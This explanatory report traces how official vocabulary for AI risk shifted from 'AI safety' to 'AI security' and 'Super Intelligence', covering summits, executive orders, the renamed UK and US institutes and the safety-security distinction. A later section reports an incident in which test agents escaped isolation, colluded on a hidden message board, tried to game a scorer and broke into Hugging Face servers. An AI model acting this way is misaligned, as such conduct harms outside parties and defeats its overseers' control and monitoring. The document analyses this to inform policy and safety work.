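# From "AI safety" to "AI security" and "superintelligence": how governments' words for advanced AI have changed, and what that signals for policy

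## "AI safety" as the official term in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024 the standard official term for preventing harm from AI systems was "AI safety". Britain used it in the names of an international summit and a new state institute, the United States founded its own AI Safety Institute, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in a network. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some governments kept the word "safety". Australia has an AI Safety Institute, and the British AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with it in May 2026.

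"AI safety" has a narrow sense and a broad one. The narrow sense covers accidents and loss of control (when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it). The broad sense also includes misuse (deliberately using an AI system to do harm, through crime, attacks or weapons) and social harms such as biased decisions or faked news. Researchers had not agreed on which sense to use when governments adopted the term. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 paper by Amodei and others that leaned towards accidents in machine learning, and a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others that counted many security problems as safety problems. In 2023, governments mostly used the term in the broad sense.

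### Name, remit and legal definition

Official vocabulary consists of the words governments use in the names of public bodies, the titles of orders and summits, and the definitions in their laws. A body's remit consists of the tasks a government gives it, the risks it has to study and any powers it holds. A legal definition is the wording in a statute, regulation or order that determines what a rule applies to, and so who has duties under it.

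In 2023, the American institute was called the US AI Safety Institute. Its remit, as the Department of Commerce (2023) announced it, was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for risks. A federal statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The department could change the institute's name and its tasks independently, and neither change would affect which systems count as AI in federal law.

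The three also change in different ways. A minister can change a name by press release, a remit changes when a government redirects staff and money, and only a legislature can rewrite a statute. An executive order, which is a US president's binding instruction to federal agencies, cannot rewrite one. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to change the word on websites, in reports and in other non-statutory material. MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the law's reach did not change.

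In 2023, governments used "safety" almost entirely in names and titles. They attached remits to the word but did not define it in law, so readers have to work out what it covered from the texts.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which does not define safety. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

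The Bletchley Declaration first discusses AI already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. It lists safety as one of many issues to address in these areas, alongside human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. It also warns of manipulated or deceptive content.

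A paragraph later they turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and wrote for the first time of "particular safety risks". They meant intentional misuse and unintended problems of control, where a system fails to follow human intent. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They said catastrophic harm was possible, "either deliberate or unintentional".

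The word "safety" has at least three meanings in the Bletchley Declaration. In the title of the summit, it stands for the whole subject. In the list of everyday issues, it appears alongside fairness and privacy. In the passage on frontier AI, it refers to grave danger, whether from attackers or from systems that nobody can control. Delegates worried about biased hiring software and delegates worried about engineered pathogens could both find their concerns in the text. The declaration does not rank the two, calling the everyday issues critically important and work on the frontier risks "especially urgent".

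The commitments are loose. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies, but allowed each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. They said that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged but did not require them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

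### The British institute's founding mission

On the summit's second day, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a permanent body to test advanced AI. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team ministers had set up earlier that year. Its mission, according to the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to make it as unlikely as possible that sudden progress in AI will catch Britain or the rest of humanity off guard.

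The diplomats at Bletchley did not define "AI safety", but this paper did, though only as a working definition for the document. It defined the term as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. The definition seems to cover almost any such harm, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or the whole world, and physical, psychological, social, economic or of another kind.

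The planned tests were more concrete. Some would look for capabilities that could help malicious people with cybercrime, biology or chemistry, mass disinformation, or getting hold of weapons. Others would examine effects on society: psychological harm, invasion of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. The institute would also check how well safeguards withstand determined attackers, and whether model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are secure against theft. Finally, it would look for signs that human overseers might lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene.

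The same paper defines AI security separately and much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage, steal from or leak information about them. Both safety and security were in scope. Under these definitions, using a chatbot to help make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, and stealing the chatbot is a security problem. People who know the institute by its present name would probably call both security problems, but the work on chemical weapons was in the plan from the start as part of safety.

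The institute had modest powers despite this very wide definition. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Because it could not ban anything, it could define its subject broadly without making companies fear new bans. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to continue funding at the 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, if the need remained.

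### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. Its title refers to "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. Its opening section lists a wide range of harms: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, the displacement and disempowerment of workers, weaker competition, and risks to national security.

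Biden then set out eight principles, of which "safe and secure" is only the first. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy and civil liberties, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The order puts discrimination under a separate principle from safety, whereas the British paper treats it as a kind of safety harm. The order does not separate the two completely, because its definition of red-teaming (structured testing to find a system's flaws) includes discriminatory outputs as well as misuse.

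The order contains 33 definitions, from "agency" to "watermarking", and none of them is of "safety". The one with most bite is "dual-use foundation model". This is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well (or that someone could easily modify to perform well) at tasks posing a serious risk to security, to the economy's security, or to public health or safety. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

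- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception

Two of these are forms of misuse, and the last is loss of control. Bias is not among them, although it is prominent elsewhere in the order.

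Biden used the Defense Production Act, a national-defence statute, to have the Commerce Department require developers of models that met this definition to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. The tests were to cover biological weapons and the possibility of self-replication. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

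Under the order, a company therefore had to file reports because of what its model could do and how much computing it took to train. If Biden had titled it an order on "secure" rather than "safe" AI and changed nothing else, the same companies would have had to file the same reports. These duties also depended on the order staying in force, whatever words agencies went on using. It is no longer in force, and AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, marks its copy of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as defunct.

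### The American institute and the "full spectrum"

On 1 November 2023, the day before she took part in the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. A White House background note, preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists "Defining AI Safety" first among the speech's goals.

In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could threaten humanity's existence. She argued that AI harms can also be existential for individuals, such as a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, or a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI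 risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities.

In the same speech she announced the US AI Safety Institute, to be housed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination and supporting privacy-preserving AI among the institute's intended specialities. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models and, on this reading, also have a role in civil rights.

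In March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of experts from companies, universities, unions and civil society that advises the president, heard evidence on what "safety" should cover. According to Qi and colleagues, participants hotly debated the new institute's scope, with some uneasy about expanded definitions of safety and others replying that nobody could meet safety objectives without them.

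NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) describes AI safety as "expansive", covering simple systems and frontier models, present discrimination and possible weapons catastrophes. The committee told the institute not to concentrate on any single aspect. Its best argument is the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. This is plainly a problem of both bias and accidents, and an engineer who has been told to work on accidents and leave bias to others will have trouble fixing it. The committee also cited a finding that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system can do, with little attention to how people use it or how it affects society.

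The committee's argument is strongest for cases like the car, where the social problem and the technical failure are the same. It is weaker for the rest of the spectrum. Even under a common name, a deepfake used for blackmail and a model that deceives its operators need different experts and probably different laws.

### The Seoul agreement on a network

The second summit, held in South Korea in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit. The word "safety" had already gone from the title, though the agreements made there use it often. On 21 May ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They stated a shared ambition to build an international network to speed up "the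 science of AI safety". Members might share information about models, monitor harms and safety incidents, and create tests and data sets together. The statement, again, does not define "AI safety". A broader text from the same meeting, the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and supervisory bodies.

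By then the name was spreading. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, and a safety unit inside the European Union's new AI Office. The network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists ten founders: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It describes them as safety institutes "and government mandated offices", so a member did not need "safety" in its own name.

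Fewer parties took part as the work moved from agreeing that AI should be safe to running tests together. Twenty-nine backed the Bletchley Declaration, eleven backed the Seoul statement, and ten founded the network. China took part only in the Bletchley Declaration.

### What the breadth bought, and what it cost

The three texts of 2023 overlap considerably. All three mention unintended harm, loss of control, misuse, bias, deceptive content and privacy. Only the American order gives sustained attention to lost jobs and weakened competition.

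That breadth probably made agreement easier. This is an inference, since none of the governments gave it as a reason, but the drafting supports it. The declaration does not define its key word, and it lets countries sort risks in their own way. A government worried mainly about weapons and a government worried mainly about discrimination could therefore sign the same text without settling which of them was right. Governments also gave up little by signing, since neither the declaration nor the British institute could compel a company to do anything.

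The breadth of "AI safety" later became a problem because it gave critics more to object to. Someone who regards work on bias and disinformation as political could reject a whole institution for having both in its remit, and someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction could reject it for covering that. In May 2024, the second critic could have quoted NAIAC, whose members wrote that the evidence for catastrophic risks was largely speculative for now. The term could also be misunderstood. Qi and colleagues warned that academics might call for "AI safety" rules and mean these to include protection against attackers without saying so, while policymakers used to separating safety from security would leave that protection out.

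The broad meaning of "AI safety" was defensible, as the case of the car shows, but its legal basis was weak. Britain had created its institute through a policy paper and the United States through a departmental announcement, so a new government in either country could change the institute's name and tasks without the legislature's approval.

Both governments changed the name. A British ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, in Parallel Parliament (2025), already refers to the AI Security Institute. The American order of 2026 is titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on the White House's site, and Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported it the same day. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* covers the task force that followed. The wording for the Pentagon's new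 office comes from a press release that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

| Date | Earlier name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | None | Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence |
| 1 November 2023 | None | US AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce (Britain) | AI Safety Institute |
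| 21 May 2024 | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit |
| 21 November 2024 | None | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2025 | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit (Paris) |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
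| February 2026 | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit (New Delhi) |
| 29 September 2026 | Artificial intelligence (US executive branch) | Super Intelligence |
| October 2026 | None | Super Intelligence Force (United States) |
| 13 November 2026 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Pentagon) | Department of War Super Intelligence Office |

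## How safety and security differ

Engineers usually separate safety from security by asking whether anyone meant to do harm. A bridge collapsing in a storm is a safety failure, while a bombing is a security failure. Applied strictly, this test gives "AI safety" a much narrower meaning than the one governments adopted in 2023. The test works well for ordinary accidents and thefts but badly for an AI system that itself behaves like an attacker.

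### Harm with and without an adversary

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Ohio State University computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system maintains confidentiality (outsiders cannot read its secrets), integrity (they cannot tamper with it) and availability (it works when authorised users need it).

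They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message and Bob recomputes when it arrives. The checksum catches accidental errors, but Eve can change the message on purpose and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

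Qi and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of probability. Safety work typically tries to minimise a system's average loss, a measure of how badly it performs, over the situations that come up in normal use, while security work tries to minimise the maximum loss over everything an attacker might try. A fault that ordinary users trigger once in a million uses barely changes the average, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time. This is why security researchers often reject a defence after a single successful attack, even if it prevents many accidents.

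They also distinguish the two by the direction of the harm. On this view, safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. This test and the intent test mostly agree, but they give different results when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it into a pedestrian. Judged by intent, this is a security problem, but judged by direction, the pedestrian's injury is a safety problem with a security cause.

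### Which word covers the other

Some writers treat safety as the broader term. According to Lin and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a scientific review that the British government supported, includes preventing malicious use under safety. It uses "security" to mean resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code. The British institute's founding paper had made roughly the same distinction.

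Others use security as the wider term. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and attack and keeping people accountable for them, and safety as helping those systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. It then shortens the framework's name to "AI Security Framework", although the framework includes 25 categories of harmful content. Cisco sells security products, which may have influenced its choice of name.

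NIST, the American standards agency, treats safety and security as separate properties. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and, separately, security, which it pairs with resilience. The law firm Metaverse Law reproduces the definitions in its guide *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This definition does not refer to intent. A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

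In 2023, the United States put an "AI Safety Institute" inside an agency whose framework treated safety as one of seven properties. The institute's remit also covered several of the others.

These choices affect who gets funding and which dangers people check for. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries. A researcher who considered such attacks a safety problem would have had to apply elsewhere, for instance to a programme at the Pentagon's research agency. Qi and colleagues also found that a 2023 technical report on a language model, by Touvron and others, used "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, and none of those five uses referred to attacks on AI. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* each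 mean both "safety" and "security".

### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" is ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how its meaning has broadened. Early work mostly concerned inputs that fool a classifier and attackers who poison training data. As models became able to write code and carry out tasks on their own, the field expanded to include protecting model weights, studying whether models make cyberattacks easier, using AI in cyber defence, and containing AI agents that might act maliciously. The paper adopts this definition and mostly leaves aside AI's role in national-security strategy, which some people now also call AI security.

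For reading government documents, it helps to keep three meanings apart:

- protecting AI systems from attack, for example by stopping a thief from copying the weights
- protecting the public from people who misuse AI, for example by making a model refuse to help with a bioweapon
- using and controlling AI for national strategy, for example by staying ahead of a rival state

A company could fully protect its model's weights from theft and still let any paying customer get weapons advice from the model. National strategy can even make systems less secure. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute argue that rushing commercial models into military use gives enemies more ways to attack, because the armed forces inherit the weaknesses of those models and their suppliers. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned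 of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and did not recommend them for operational use.

The meanings also overlap in practice. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority in AI security. It would discourage foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, so it concerns both guarding models and national strategy. The ranking comes from a workshop of 14 people and is best read as the view of people inside the field. Several co-authors disclose that their companies could profit from the recommendations, although RAND, the research institute where some of the others work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The experts also ranked a standard set of terms among the ten most cost-effective measures.

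### Five cases

The table sorts five cases by the two tests, intent and attack.

| Case | Did anyone intend the harm? | Did anyone attack a system? | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring model | No | No | Safety, or fairness |
| A stolen model | Yes | Yes | Security |
| A chatbot that helps a novice with a weapon | The user did, the developer did not | Only if the user had to break a safeguard | Both |
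| A model that deceives its developer | No person did | Not from outside | Safety |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | No person did | Yes, AI agents did | Both |

A hiring model trained on a company's past decisions might mark women down because the company used to hire few of them. Nobody intended this, so Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem. NIST would call it a fairness problem, and its definition of safety hardly fits, since a rejected applicant has not lost life, health or property. The intent test can't resolve the disagreement because it has only two categories, safety and security. It works even less well if the employer wants the model to discriminate. The harm is then deliberate, but a security team has no intruder to keep out, because the employer owns the system.

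The stolen model is the easiest case because it clearly has all three parts of a security problem that Lin and colleagues identify: an asset (the weights), an adversary (the thief) and a vulnerability (the gap in the defences). If an employee published the weights by mistake, there would be no adversary, so the leak would count as a safety problem under the strict test, even though the damage might be the same and the same access controls would have prevented it.

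The case of the chatbot and the novice is harder to classify, because "unintended" depends on whose intentions count. The novice wants the weapon, but the developer does not want to supply it. The definition of security applies if the novice tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards (a jailbreak), but not if the model answers a plain question, because then nobody has attacked its data, algorithms or operations.

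Qi and colleagues use this sort of misuse to argue that developers need both kinds of work. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safety measure that works well on people who ask openly and give up, but developers also have to defend the refusals against people who keep trying. Critics of jailbreak research reply that the bomb recipes models produce are too naive to be dangerous. A security researcher would still count the broken safeguard as a failure, since the next model may produce better recipes. The distinction could also matter in an American court, where a company with no safeguards might be liable for the harm, but one that followed best practice might not be if a user broke through.

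When a model deceives its developer, no human adversary is involved, so Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives (goals that differ from what the developers wanted) and power-seeking under safety. But safety methods often assume that faults turn up more or less at random, so that enough testing will find the common ones. A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere breaks this assumption, and its developer has to plan for the worst case, as a security engineer would. This applies whether or not the model really has intentions, as long as its failures are concentrated in situations that nobody is checking.

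### The break-in at Hugging Face

This problem occurred in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) could exploit flaws in programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

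OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, and were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, over 90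 per cent quickly took part.

OpenAI attributes the incident to misalignment and missing safeguards. The misaligned agents cheated, kept working on hopeless tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. None of this helped their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat. The tests also lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, and the company's monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

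These last two figures are the company's own. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's report. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ a little on motive, since OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online.

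For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security incident. An intruder got in using stolen credentials and unknown software flaws, and the company's defenders had to shut it out whether it was a person or a program. For OpenAI, it was also a safety failure, because its own system did serious harm that nobody there had wanted. The usual definitions don't fit this case well, because OpenAI's model was both an asset and an adversary. Lin and colleagues list the model among the assets to protect, and the possible adversaries they list are all people: hackers, criminals, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

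Gekker and colleagues had already counted the containment of malicious agents as AI security and recommended research on models that attack the computers they run on. But a stronger sandbox (an isolated computer for running untrusted programs) does not change the behaviour that made the agents look for a way out, and better training does not fix flaws in the sandbox. OpenAI's plans therefore include separate measures for alignment and for security and monitoring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

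### Whether "safety" should keep its engineering meaning

In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, "safety" has a technical meaning that is decades older than AI policy. Khlaaf and West want to protect that meaning, and they quote an international standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before engineers can call anything safe. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular parts. At the strictest of four standard levels, a protective system may fail at most once per 10,000 times it has to act.

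A developer shows that it has met the requirement by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies use the term for something different. In their reading, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set targets, whereas a safety case is meant to prove that a system meets a target already set. Other companies promise that a model will not cause a "catastrophe" without defining the word or saying how likely one may be. A military official who recognizes the terms may then approve a system that has not undergone the checks they normally imply. The companies also end up deciding how much risk everyone else has to bear, a decision Khlaaf and West think belongs to democratic institutions.

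They add that the loose meaning of "safety" makes it easy to mock. Vice President J. D. Vance contrasted "hand-wringing about safety" with building reliable power plants, but safety engineering is a large part of what makes them reliable. They don't think "security" solves the problem, and they warn against putting security threats ahead of safety hazards because each can cause the other. They also criticise Britain's institute, which already had its present name when they wrote, for testing general capabilities instead of particular uses.

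The argument is convincing about certification. A hospital or an army that is going to rely on a model needs to know how often it fails at that job, and a general test of capabilities doesn't measure that. The Hugging Face incident supports this too, since OpenAI found that behaviour differed so much between setups. The argument is weaker where Khlaaf and West dismiss worries about autonomous models as speculative, and deny that these worries or the misuse of models belong to safety engineering. They wrote that in April 2025, and fifteen months later agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Such behaviour is no longer speculative, although engineers still can't put a reliable failure rate on it, which makes it hard to fit into Starr's method.

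Qi and colleagues, writing a year before Khlaaf and West, were less concerned with who gets to define the word. They proposed that anyone managing AI risk should name safety and security separately and then deal with both in one process. They point to American medical device manufacturers, which already had to follow a risk-management process for safety. The Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Nuclear regulation developed separately for accidents and sabotage, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since suggested that the two communities work together more.

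The two positions are more compatible than they look. A regulator could keep the strict engineering definition, require a safety case for each use, and also require the developer to show how it deals with attackers. The two sides disagree mainly over what counts as safety. Qi and colleagues include uncontrolled AI and treat malicious use as a matter for both fields, while Khlaaf and West would leave most of this out.

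A joint process would also have to make trade-offs. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate in ordinary use. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated text or pictures, help when nobody is trying to get rid of them, but a determined forger can often remove them. Qi and colleagues think policymakers confuse these two situations, writing rules that would help honest users recognise AI content and expecting the same rules to stop forgers.

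## How Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from official names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute on 3 June. Both men described the renamed bodies' tasks, which differ from those of 2023 in ways the names do not show.

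### The AI Security Institute

Axios (2025) reported the British plan a day before the official announcement, alongside Vice President Vance's remark in Paris on "hand-wringing about safety". In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Their examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

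Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its work would include looking for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had said they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess frontier models. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) described this as work on "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning abilities that could help with both civilian research and weapons.

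On 24 February, Kyle wrote to Onwurah and made a written statement, which appears in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The table compares these three 2025 texts with the founding paper the UK government published in November 2023.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| Other crime | Cybercrime in general | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team |
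| Large-scale disinformation | Named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Excluded, and left to other parts of the department |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the planned tests | Excluded |
| Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation | Named | Not named |
| Strength of models' safeguards | Named | Not named |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for early tests | Missing from the press release, but in the letter and the statement |
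| Open and closed models | Both | Both |
| Partners in government | AI policy and regulation teams | Home Office, defence laboratory, national cyber security centre |
| Powers over companies | None | None announced |

Bias is the topic the institute most clearly lost. The institute had planned to test for bias and had considered building tools to find it in training data. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with these matters in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported projects against bias and discrimination. At least on paper, then, the government moved the subject to other officials rather than abandoning it.

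That arrangement lasted about seventeen months. In July 2026 the government scrapped Kyle's old department, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. AI policy and dealings with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank, described a three-way split, with science and innovation going to the business department and digital matters to the culture department. Responsibility for biased AI could plausibly fall to any of the three.

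The exclusion of freedom of speech is stranger, because the institute had not planned to work on it. The closest work in the 2023 plan was testing for disinformation and manipulation, which a critic might have seen as a first step towards policing opinions. Kyle may have been responding to that suspicion.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. They were right about weapons and cyberattacks, which came first in the 2023 plan. Their claim is harder to reconcile with the plan's section on effects on society, one of the four areas for early testing. But Hogarth may have been describing how his scientists had spent their time, which could have differed from the plan.

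The government's documents on the renaming barely mentioned loss of control. The press release of 14 February left it out. Ten days later Kyle raised it in both the letter and the statement, citing the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. He wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He did not use the phrase "loss of control", and he presented the problem as a future risk, whereas the founding paper had put it among the institute's first tests. The AI Security Institute now lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. Its research on autonomy includes whether a model can copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

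### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American change took longer and was messier. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 soon after taking office in January 2025. The revocation did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). In it he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made it national policy to keep and increase American dominance in AI. He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions until they had finished.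 The advisers also had 180 days to produce an AI action plan.

Trump's order does not name the institute. It uses the word "safe" only once, when citing the title of Biden's order, and it uses the definition of AI already in federal law. Trump had removed the policy the institute worked under and left officials to decide what to do with the institute.

For a few weeks the administration looked likely to close the institute. Axios (2025) reported on 20 February that the institute's staff had not been invited to the Paris summit, and that the administration was now targeting them in its mass dismissals of recent recruits still on probation. Most of the staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for". By the end of May it had narrowly escaped the worst of the cuts.

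Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its cooperation agreement with the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. This supports Wired's account of the added request, but the evidence for the removed terms is Wired's own report.

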